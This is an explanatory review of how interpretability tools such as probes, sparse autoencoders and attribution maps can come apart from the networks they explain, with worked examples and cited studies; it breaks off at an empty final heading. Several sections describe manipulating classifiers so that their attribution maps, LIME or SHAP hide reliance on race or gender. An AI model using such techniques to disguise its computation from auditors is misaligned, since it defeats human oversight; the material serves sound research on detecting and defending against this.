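# When interpretability tools and the models they explain come apart

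## What does it mean for an explanation to come apart from the model?

Interpretability is the field of artificial intelligence research that studies what neural networks have learned and why they produce the outputs they do. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers without recording what they mean, so engineers can't understand the network just by reading them. Some interpretability tools colour the parts of a photograph that mattered to a classification, some list the concepts that seem active while a language model processes a sentence, and others produce a description in English. Developers use these tools for debugging, and safety researchers hope they will reveal problems that testing a model's outputs cannot, such as hidden deception.

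With all of these tools, a person looks at an explanation that is separate from the network itself. A heat map is a picture computed from a classifier, and a list of concepts often comes from an extra network trained afterwards. Either the explanation or the original network can change while the other stays the same. The explanation can also look informative when the original network has learned nothing.

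### Networks as functions

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network as a chain of simpler functions called layers. With three layers,

f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))).

The input x is a list of numbers that encodes an image or a text. Each layer of the model transforms the list it receives into a new one, and the last layer produces the output, which is a score for each possible label or, in a language model, for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The lists between the input and the output are the activations, and they differ from input to input. The weights are the numbers inside each layer that determine how it transforms its list, and they stay fixed after training.

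A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that a quantity depends on. Each slope is the rate at which the quantity would change if that number changed very slightly. Training uses the gradient of the network's error with respect to its weights, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Some explanation tools instead use the gradient of the output with respect to the input.

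### The tools and where they sit

The underlying model, f, is the network under study. An explanation tool, E, takes f and an input, x, and returns something a person can read, called the readout, E(f, x). Common tools differ a good deal in how closely the readout depends on f.

An attribution map scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to the output. The simplest version is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) describes this gradient as measuring how infinitesimal changes in each pixel change the prediction. A gradient map needs no extra training because it is computed directly from the model.

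A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to take a model's activations at one layer and predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. The model stays frozen during this training. Good accuracy shows that the property can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is another separately trained network. It exists because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. An encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z that is almost entirely zeros, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ by adding up one direction for each non-zero entry. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard training objective as the average of

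‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first part punishes bad reconstruction, the second punishes using many directions, and λ sets the balance. Each direction, together with the inputs that switch it on, is a dictionary feature. Its label usually comes from an automated summary of those inputs.

A transcoder has the same sparse structure, but it learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input. Researchers can therefore substitute it for the layer, and a model with layers substituted in this way is called a replacement model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that claims about what a language model "represents" are often claims about such a stand-in, and their reliability depends on how closely it matches the original.

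In a concept bottleneck model, the readout is part of the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as two steps. One function maps the input to scores for named concepts, and another computes the answer from those scores. A bird classifier might first score "hooked beak" and "yellow breast" and then name the species. Training such a model requires labels for the concepts as well as the answers.

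Written explanations can come from several sources. A separate language model usually writes the labels for dictionary features. Other systems fine-tune a language model to describe activations in words. A chatbot's underlying model writes its own step-by-step reasoning before it answers, but nothing in ordinary training forces that text to match the model's internal computation.

### Three ways for a readout to go wrong

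Decoupling occurs when either a readout or the computation it describes changes and the other does not. The comparison can vary either the model or the input, setting E(f, x) against E(f′, x) for an altered model f′ or against E(f, x′) for an altered input x′.

The frozen readout is easier to overlook because a stable explanation seems like a good one. Ladner and Althoff describe an extreme case in which a stand-in network is built so that the same harmless features are active for every input. It would score perfectly on any test of stability, whatever the underlying model was doing.

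A third problem can occur even when nothing has changed. A readout can earn a good score that it would also have earned if the model had learned nothing. The standard example is a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from machine learning, in which attribution maps, probes and SAEs all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

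The remedy is a null comparison, which means running the same tool where the learned structure is absent and comparing the scores. One of the paper's experiments used BERT, an older language model, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At every layer, probes on BERT's activations predicted whether a review was positive far better than random guessing. The experimenters then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with freshly randomised weights. No layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, though the later layers showed an upward trend. Random layers still preserve some information about the input words, and a probe can learn from that information alone.

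The arithmetic of the test is simple. With B random copies, of which k score at least as well as the real model,

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

Twenty randomised copies are enough to reach p = 0.048 if none matches the real score. What is randomised matters more than the number of copies. Randomising every weight tests whether training contributed anything. Keeping the model's word vectors and randomising only the later layers tests what those layers add to them. If the probe fails the null comparison, its score is no evidence that the model has the property, though the model may still have it.

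### Four senses of "the same computation"

Saying that a readout changed while the computation stayed the same requires a standard for what counts as the same computation. At least four standards are in use, and they lead to different conclusions.

The loosest standard for agreement between an explanation and a model requires the same answer on one input. The next strictest requires the same outputs on all realistic data. Anders and colleagues imagine a bank whose loan classifier sees each applicant's income and tax, where tax is always 40% of income. Two classifiers can agree about every applicant who could exist and still disagree about an impossible one with a large income and no tax bill. Ordinary testing would never find the difference.

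A stricter standard requires the same activations at every layer. Klabunde and colleagues note that similar outputs can arise from quite different activations, so this standard rules out some pairs of models that the output standard accepts. The strictest standard requires the same weights, which guarantees the same activations and outputs for the same input. It can be too strict to be useful, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the weight file but not the function. When only the input varies, as with a paraphrase, the weights are the same by definition, so comparing them is uninformative.

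A probe can give opposite answers for two networks that compute the same function. In one network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, the first layer copies the input (a, b) and the second adds the two numbers, so the input (3, 1) gives the activation (3, 1) and the output 4. A second network rotates the activations by a quarter turn, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a), and its second layer subtracts the first number from the second. There, the same input gives the activation (−1, 3) and the output 3 − (−1) = 4. Both networks give the same output for every input, but a probe that reports whether the first activation is positive returns "yes" for (3, 1) in the first network and "no" in the second.

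This is decoupling if we judge by outputs, since the readout flipped and the function did not change. But the activations did change and the probe detected it, so there is no decoupling if we judge by activations. That second conclusion is less certain because some researchers treat activations that differ only by a rotation as equivalent.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove the general version for two-layer linear networks. If W₁ and W₂ are the layers' weight matrices, replacing them with QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves their product unchanged, and the output depends on the weights only through that product. They moved such a network through a series of equivalent weight settings and found that a decoder trained on the first set of activations soon stopped working. To show how much activations can vary without affecting predictions,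 they also took a network that recognises handwritten digits and reshaped its activations for 1,024 images until, plotted together, they resembled a picture of two elephants. This did not change any of the predicted labels in the training set.

Real networks probably do not vary this freely. Braun and colleagues also show that the linear networks that best withstand small random errors in their weights must have a particular pattern of similarities between activations, which the training data determine. Their activations can still rotate, though, which is enough to break a fixed probe.

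Much of the argument over whether a tool is faithful depends on which standard the critic has adopted, often without saying so. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) identifies an assumption behind many published tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that holds, a tool that explains two such models differently must be wrong about at least one of them. Barez and colleagues reject the assumption because one of two models with identical behaviour may rely on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut, in which case different readouts would be correct. A readout that changes while the outputs do not is therefore strong evidence against a tool meant to describe input–output behaviour, but much weaker evidence against one meant to describe internals.

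### When the model itself is fragile

Another assumption is that if a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, its reasoning must have been similar. This leads to a popular stability test, which changes the input slightly and checks that the predicted label stays the same. The test then divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and a high ratio counts against the tool.

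In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) object that the model may not have behaved the same way on the two inputs. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points and nudged some of the points. Every nudged point kept its label, but some produced activations far from the original point's and close to those of the other class. An explanation that stayed constant there would have hidden a real difference. They propose dividing the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the activations, and taking the largest ratio over nearby inputs. If the explanation changes by 40% while the activations change by 50%, the ratio is a modest 0.8. If the activations change by only 1%, the ratio is 40, which indicates a problem with the tool. This measure can understate instability, since activations may change a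 lot in directions that later layers ignore. Another version divides by the change in the output scores instead.

Ladner and Althoff report that a paraphrase changed a tool's reading from one about growing a pathogen to one about workplace culture. They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own next-token prediction in 21% of cases. Some of the change in the tool's readings therefore comes from the model, and nobody can tell how much comes from the tool without measuring how both respond.

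### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes the computation that produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a person. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasoning that the model never did. A text generator trained to imitate explanations written by people is likely to produce explanations of this kind, because its training rewards explanations that sound right.

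Asking people whether an explanation looks good cannot measure its faithfulness, and neither can checking whether it helps them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and their results would improve, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers.

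Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs and whose paper presents the company's own model, offer a testable definition based on intervention, a deliberate change to the input or to the model's internal state. If an attribution map gives a word a score of 2, removing that word should lower the output score by about 2, within a stated tolerance. They also require the intervention to be of a kind included in the model's training. Replacing a word with zeros may create an input unlike any in training, and the model's response is then little evidence of the word's normal role.

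The tolerance matters because most tools cannot be perfectly faithful. A readout is shorter than the computation it summarises, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that collecting such counterexamples was unproductive. They asked instead for measures of how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

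## Can an attribution map change while the model's predictions stay the same?

An attribution map can change almost completely while the model's predictions stay the same. Researchers have done this by changing the input too slightly for a person to notice, and by changing the model but not the input. Both methods work because most attribution maps are computed from gradients, and a network's gradients can change a lot while its output barely changes.

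### Three formulas

Let x be an image, written as a list of D pixel values, and let g(x) be the classifier's score for the class it predicts. The simplest map is the gradient,

h(x) = ∂g/∂x,

which gives one slope per pixel. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of its pixel,

h(x) = x ⊙ ∂g/∂x,

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. For a linear model, whose score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, each product is exactly the amount that entry adds to the score. Networks are not linear, so the slope at the input may differ a great deal from the slopes nearby. Integrated gradients therefore averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x̄, often a black image, to the input:

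h(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂g(x̄ + t(x − x̄))/∂x dt.

Sarpong and Commey's survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a property of integrated gradients called completeness, which means that the entries of the map add up to g(x) − g(x̄). Many different maps have that same total.

### Changing the input

Suppose a model's score is the larger of its two inputs. At (1.001, 1), only the first input affects the score, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (1, 1.001), the gradient is (0, 1). The score is 1.001 both times and the inputs are nearly identical, but the attribution moves entirely from the first input to the second.

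Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how to do this deliberately to an image classifier. They altered a photograph of a dog, almost imperceptibly, until its map looked like the map for a photograph of a cat. Given a target map hᵗ, the method searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

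where g now stands for the scores of all the classes. The first part pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the scores where they were, and γ sets the balance. The search resembles training, except that it adjusts the pixels and leaves the weights alone.

One obstacle is that most image classifiers use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network consists of flat pieces joined at sharp folds. The gradient is constant on each piece, so the search has no slope to follow. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced ReLU during the search with a rounded version,

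softplus_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^{βz}),

which comes closer to ReLU as β grows. They then tested the finished images on the original ReLU network. They ran 100 attacks for each of six attribution methods, including the three above, on a widely used classifier called VGG-16. The maps closely resembled their targets, every predicted label stayed the same, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

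Their explanation is geometric. All the images that receive the same score form a surface, much as all the points at one height on a hill form a contour line, and the gradient always points at right angles to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it swings the gradient round without changing the score. For softplus networks whose gradient does not vanish nearby, they prove that two points p and p₀ on the same surface satisfy

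‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| d(p, p₀) ≤ βC d(p, p₀).

Here h is the gradient scaled to length one, λ_max is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood, d is the distance measured along the surface, and C depends on the weights. Two images can have similar pixel values but be far apart along a crumpled surface, and the bound then allows a large change in the map.

Because the bound shrinks as β does, the remedy is to compute the map from a copy of the network that uses softplus with a small β, around 1, and keep the ReLU network for predictions. This recovered the original maps from the manipulated images. An older method called SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, protected the maps about equally well but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but with much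 less success.

Smoothing also makes the map describe a slightly different function from the one making the predictions. In the two-input example, rounding off the fold with β = 1 gives a map of about (0.50, 0.50) at both points, which is stable and arguably fairer, but the rounded model's score is 1.69 instead of 1.001. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) prove in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* that SmoothGrad's map is likewise exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model, and that more blurring gives a tighter limit on how fast the map can change.

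It is also unclear how much of the original instability came from the attribution method. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, share Agarwal and colleagues' worry that stability tests may count a weakness in the network against the method, in this case because the tests largely ignore differences in the model's outputs. They propose a stricter definition of similar inputs and train a generative network to produce them. Their objection applies only partly to Dombrowski and colleagues' attack, which holds every class score nearly constant. But the attack doesn't hold the activations constant, so the network may have computed the same scores somewhat differently.

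### Changing the model

Anders and colleagues altered the classifier and left the images unchanged. They made the common assumption that realistic inputs fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels has D = 1,024 values, and almost every combination of them looks like static. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, built a set of handwritten digits of this size that vary in only d = 10 independent ways, so the digits lie on a ten-dimensional surface in a 1,024-dimensional space.

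Training examples all lie on the surface. They determine how the score should change from one realistic digit to another, which fixes the slopes in d directions. The other D − d slopes describe steps towards images that nobody will ever submit, and training leaves them more or less to chance. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier and any target map there is a second classifier that gives the same output everywhere on the surface, while its gradient map h satisfies

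(1/D) Σᵢ (hᵢ − hᵢᵗ)² ≤ d/D.

The proof relies on a result from differential geometry that lets us extend a function beyond a surface and freely choose its slopes at right angles to that surface. Setting those D − d slopes to the target's values makes their error zero. The d slopes along the surface cannot change, but if we first rescale both maps so that every entry lies between −0.5 and 0.5, each of these slopes adds at most 1 to the total error. The average error is then at most d/D, which for the digits is 10/1,024, or just under 0.01.

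The theorem shows that such a classifier exists but not how to build one from a real network, so Anders and colleagues trained one. They used an objective like the one for altering images, but adjusted the network's weights instead of the image. The target map was a picture of the number 42. On three standard image sets, the manipulated networks produced maps showing a 42 even for test images not used in the manipulation, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single manipulated network controlled the maps for gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients at once, although the theorem does not cover integrated gradients.

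Their loan example, in which tax is always 40% of income, shows the mechanism with three numbers. The bank scores applicants on gender (1 for men, −1 for women), income and taxes, with weights (0.9, 0.1, 0), and the sum 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant. The bank can add any multiple of that sum to the score without changing a single decision. Adding 1,000 times (0, 0.4, −1) to the weights gives (0.9, 400.1, −1000). For a man with an income of 1 and taxes of 0.4, gradient times input gives:

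| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Manipulated classifier | 0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | 1.0 |

Gender's share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, falls from 90% to about 0.1%. The discrimination is just as severe, since a woman with the same finances scores 1.8 points lower under either classifier. The classifiers' scores differ only for applicants who could not exist. For one with taxes of 0.41, the original score is still 1.0 but the manipulated score is −9.0, which correspond to probabilities of 73% and roughly 0.01%.

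Tools that don't use gradients have the same weakness if they query the model on unrealistic inputs. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on randomly altered copies of an input. SHAP estimates how the output changes as features are added in different orders, and fills in the missing features from other records. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) trained a detector to recognise these artificial inputs, then built a classifier that used only race on records the detector judged real and only an irrelevant feature on the rest. They tested it on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The irrelevant feature replaced race as the top feature in LIME's ranking for every defendant in the test set, and in SHAP's for 84% of them. The version built to fool LIME always made the same decisions as a classifier that used only race, and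 the version built to fool SHAP did so 91% of the time.

### Is the new map wrong?

A defender of gradients can reply that the manipulated loan classifier's map is correct. The manipulated classifier is a different function from the original, since the two give the impossible applicant different scores, and the map describes that function accurately. If income rises by 0.01 while taxes stay fixed, the manipulated score rises by about 4 points and the original by 0.001, a difference of about 4,000 times. On this view, the mistake is treating a gradient as the reason for a prediction.

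Whether that defence succeeds depends on whether the user wanted to learn about the model or the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, illustrate the difference with two versions of SHAP. One fills in missing features independently of the known ones, which creates unrealistic combinations but gives no credit to features the model ignores. The other fills them in with values that usually accompany the known ones, which keeps the inputs realistic but spreads credit among correlated features. For a model predicting deaths from health survey data, the second version gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use.

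Chen and colleagues recommend the first version for a rejected loan applicant, who needs to know what this particular model responds to. They trained a classifier on real loans and replaced each applicant's features with average values, one at a time, in the order each version ranked them. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the first version's ranking. This is unsurprising, because the experiment changed each feature without changing those correlated with it, as the first version assumes. The second version did better when the aim was to learn about the world. When 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, it identified more of those 40 than the first version did.

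The manipulated bank's map is true to the model but misleading. It correctly shows how the score would change if one input changed alone, but no applicant's income changes without a change in tax. For someone who earns 1 more and pays 0.4 more in tax, the score rises by 400.1 − 400 = 0.1, exactly as in the original. A person checking how the bank treats real applicants would want that figure. The defence is therefore right about the gradient and about the two functions being different, but that does not make the map good evidence about decisions on real data.

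There is also a case in which the defence has much less to stand on. A classifier usually turns its scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function,

pᵢ = e^{zᵢ} / Σⱼ e^{zⱼ}.

Adding the same quantity s(x) to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same number, so the probabilities stay the same for every possible input. But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of s, which the manipulator can choose freely. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) makes this argument against gradient maps in general. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates it on an image classifier, where the change badly distorted maps computed from the scores but left maps computed from the probabilities unchanged.

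One can still say that the scores are a new function, but their common shift has no effect on anything the classifier outputs. Fortunately the cure is simple. The gradient of the log-probability is

∇log pₖ = ∇zₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ,

and since the probabilities add up to 1, any common shift cancels. This does nothing for the loan example, where the probabilities themselves differ once an input leaves the data surface.

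### Keeping only realistic changes

Anders and colleagues' own remedy is to project the gradient onto the data surface, which means discarding the part of it at right angles to the surface. Two classifiers that agree everywhere on the surface must have the same slopes along it, so their projected maps are identical. In the loan example the direction to remove is n = (0, 0.4, −1), and the projected weights are

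w − (w·n / n·n) n.

This gives about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both the original and the manipulated classifier, and gender is again by far the largest entry. Like body mass index in the health survey, taxes now get a small attribution even though the original classifier didn't use them.

Variants of SHAP that keep to realistic inputs involve the same trade-off. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) reports that altering a model only where data are scarce substantially shifted the ordinary SHAP values. Values that condition on the known features moved less, but could be biased when features were highly correlated. The paper's method restricts SHAP to the region where data lie, and its values stayed closer overall to those for the unaltered model.

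Nobody knows the exact surface on which photographs lie, so in practice it has to be estimated. For simple images, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat plane through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. For CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the neighbours were too far apart, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and rebuilds it. They took the directions in which its output could vary as the directions of the surface. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they say larger image sets such as ImageNet would be challenging and require a lot of computation. Projection also discards real information. A projected map doesn't show that the manipulated bank classifier would score the impossible applicant −9.0, which matters if corrupted or unusual records ever reach the classifier.

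Bordt and colleagues offer some evidence that the part of a map along the surface is the useful part. When they split maps for their digits in two, the part along the surface had visible structure and the rest looked like scattered spots. For a 3, the structured part often counted against the regions that would turn it into an 8. They also measured what fraction of a map's length lay along the surface. All four gradient methods they tested scored higher than a random map would, which is about √(10/1,024), or 0.1. But they point out that anything projected onto the surface will look structured, even a random map. A clean-looking projected map is therefore weak evidence that the model uses what the map highlights.

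A network could be accurate without its gradients lying along the surface. Under ordinary training, the gradients became less aligned with the surface as the network fitted its labels more closely. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to raise its error as much as possible, improved the alignment on every data set tested.

### What training can do for stability

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, has a large effect on the stability of attribution maps. Larger steps tend to steer training towards functions with less curvature, which they prove under idealised conditions. They measured sensitivity as the largest change in a map's direction that a small input change could cause, with a penalty for changing the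 outputs. The scale runs up to about 2. For a ResNet50 classifier with ten classes, a well-chosen learning rate cut sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 77% to 83%. Penalising curvature directly gave almost the same result but took about four times as much computation.

Mehrpanah and colleagues also tested the older remedy, replacing ReLU with softplus, on a trained network. Sensitivity fell to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the ReLU network for predictions, so their users would never see such a drop. But their maps would still come from the smoothed copy, which at Mehrpanah and colleagues' setting classified images no better than chance.

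The gains often did not extend to maps made from attention weights, the numbers that set how much each part of a transformer's input draws on the others. Softmax forces these weights to add up to 1, and larger learning rates concentrate them on fewer positions, so an attacker can change them more. Replacing softmax with an unnormalised alternative restored the gains, but requires training the network from scratch.

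Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found a complication with adversarial training. It made maps sparser and less sensitive to noise in the image, but worsened a measure that divides the change in the map by the change in the model's output scores. Part of this may be arithmetic: adversarial training makes the outputs steadier, and a smaller divisor gives a larger ratio. They then added a block near the start of the network that blurs its internal feature maps, the grids of activations that respond to patterns in the image. For plain gradient maps the results were:

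| Data set | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Map change relative to output change | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Map change relative to output change | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Map change relative to output change | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

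Smoothing reversed some of the damage on each data set, though very little on CIFAR-10, and ordinary training still had the lowest ratio on all of them. The loss of accuracy is large, especially on ImageNette. In a study with 65 graduate students, the average trust rating rose from 2.02 out of 5 with ordinary training to 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing added. Those ratings measure how plausible the maps looked, and the students put more trust in the less accurate classifiers.

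Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, leave the network alone and change how the tool divides the credit. Like integrated gradients, their method follows a path from a baseline to the image. At each step it shares out the change in the score among the pixels, giving pixel i the fraction

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is the slope for that pixel and τ is a setting that controls how evenly the credit spreads. When the input changes slightly, the resulting change in the map splits approximately into two parts,

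∫₀¹ (wᵢ Δḟ + Δwᵢ ḟ) dt,

where ḟ is the rate at which the score changes along the path. The first part reflects a real change in how the model responds, and the second a change in how the tool shares out the credit. Raising τ shrinks the limit on the second part in proportion to 1/(2τ), while the limit on the first does not depend on τ.

Across eleven networks, the method's maps were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method, but its average lead was only 0.44% on tests of whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction. Raising τ further would eventually give every pixel an equal share, making the map very stable, but it wouldn't show which pixels mattered. The analysis also assumes a fixed model, so it offers no guarantee against a classifier that someone has altered on inputs away from the data.

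## Does an attribution map change when the model does?

Some attribution maps barely change when the network behind them loses everything it learned. They can still look convincing because they trace the outlines of whatever is in the picture. Researchers test for this by damaging a network and comparing its maps from before and after.

### Two randomisation tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests. The first replaces trained weights with random numbers. In the cascading version, the experimenter randomises the layer nearest the output, computes new maps for the same images, then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no trained weights remain. In the other version, the experimenter randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest as trained, to see which layers the map depends on.

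In the second test, the experimenter shuffles the training labels, so a picture of a 0 may be labelled 7, and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network can only do this by memorising, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps match those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps cannot explain how images relate to labels.

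Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are. Rank correlation orders the pixels of each map by score and measures how well the two orders agree. It is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It can use the signed scores or their absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel counted for or against the class. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps by their averages, their variation and how closely their patterns match.

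Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on a large photograph classifier and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Grad-CAM weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by its average effect on the class score, then adds the maps up. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient from the output back to the input but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, which gives much cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

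In maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. The correlation between the original and new maps stayed high for absolute values, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began. The maps still highlighted the same pixels, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, no longer matched. Someone looking only at absolute values could easily miss this change.

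A method's result can also vary between studies. SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially in Adebayo and colleagues' label test, but *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on a crop disease classifier, reports that SmoothGrad partly failed the weight test. When only the final classifier layer was randomised, the correlation between old and new maps was 0.75 for SmoothGrad and 0.39 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to about 0.3 only after earlier layers were also randomised.

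### Why a map can ignore what the network learned

One cause is the structure of convolutional networks, in which small filters slide across the image. Suppose a network has a single filter with weights (2, −3, 2), applies ReLU at each position, and adds up the results. Part of its input is a row of pixels that jumps from dark to bright:

1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5.

The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the weights that reach it from positions where ReLU is on. In the flat regions every position is on, so the gradient is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. At the first bright pixel the filter gives 2 − 15 + 10 = −3, ReLU switches that position off, and the three pixels around it each lose one weight. The gradient map is

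1, 1, 1, −1, 4, −1, 1, 1.

The attribution map marks the edge even though the network is untrained and its weights are arbitrary. Adebayo and colleagues make the same argument in two dimensions. Multiplying by the input adds another source of structure, because the map is then zero wherever a pixel is zero, as in the black background of a digit, whatever the weights are.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain the failure of guided backpropagation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* by proving that, in a three-layer network with random weights and enough filters, its map is approximately the input image. About half of all random filters respond positively to any given patch, and ReLU keeps only those. Their average points in the direction of the patch because their other components cancel. The plain gradient multiplies each filter by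 a random positive or negative weight from the next layer, which reduces the average to noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the average still points in the direction of the patch. About a thousand filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

Nie and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation on an intact, trained VGG-16 gave almost the same map whichever class they chose to explain. Such a map can't show why the network scored one class above another.

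Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found similar behaviour in several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the class score backwards and shares it among the neurons that contributed. Some versions pass back only positive contributions. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron sends 60% of its relevance to the one directly below and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the "cat" neuron, the split is (0.6, 0.4) after one layer, then (0.52, 0.48), then (0.504, 0.496). Starting from "dog" gives the mirror image, so after three layers the two maps are nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, long chains of such layers converge on one pattern, and the last layer can change only the pattern's overall scale. On VGG-16, this kind of LRP gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" and "King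 Charles spaniel". DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions mix, was the only method of this family to avoid the problem in their experiments.

### The choice of images

A digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that similar maps would then be correct and would reveal nothing about the method. In their terms the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the model learns and which images the experimenter uses. They propose averaging the difference between the two maps over several tasks,

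Σₜ [E(fₜ, x) − E(f′, x)] P(t | x),

where fₜ is a network trained on task t, f′ is a random one, and P(t | x) is the probability that image x comes from task t.

They then built tasks in which they knew which part of the image the network had to use. In one, they erased the lower half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. Each reached 99% accuracy. In a third, they paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object each time, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network.

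Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, but comparing two trained networks on the same image is arguably a better test than comparing a trained network with a random one, because both trained networks are realistic. Their result is consistent with the theorem about random networks. Training can make early filters stop responding to irrelevant objects, and guided backpropagation would show that change even if its maps didn't depend on the layers that distinguish between classes. The method may therefore reveal some of what a network has learned to detect, but not why it assigned a particular label. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the randomisation test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed their version.

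### How much should the map change?

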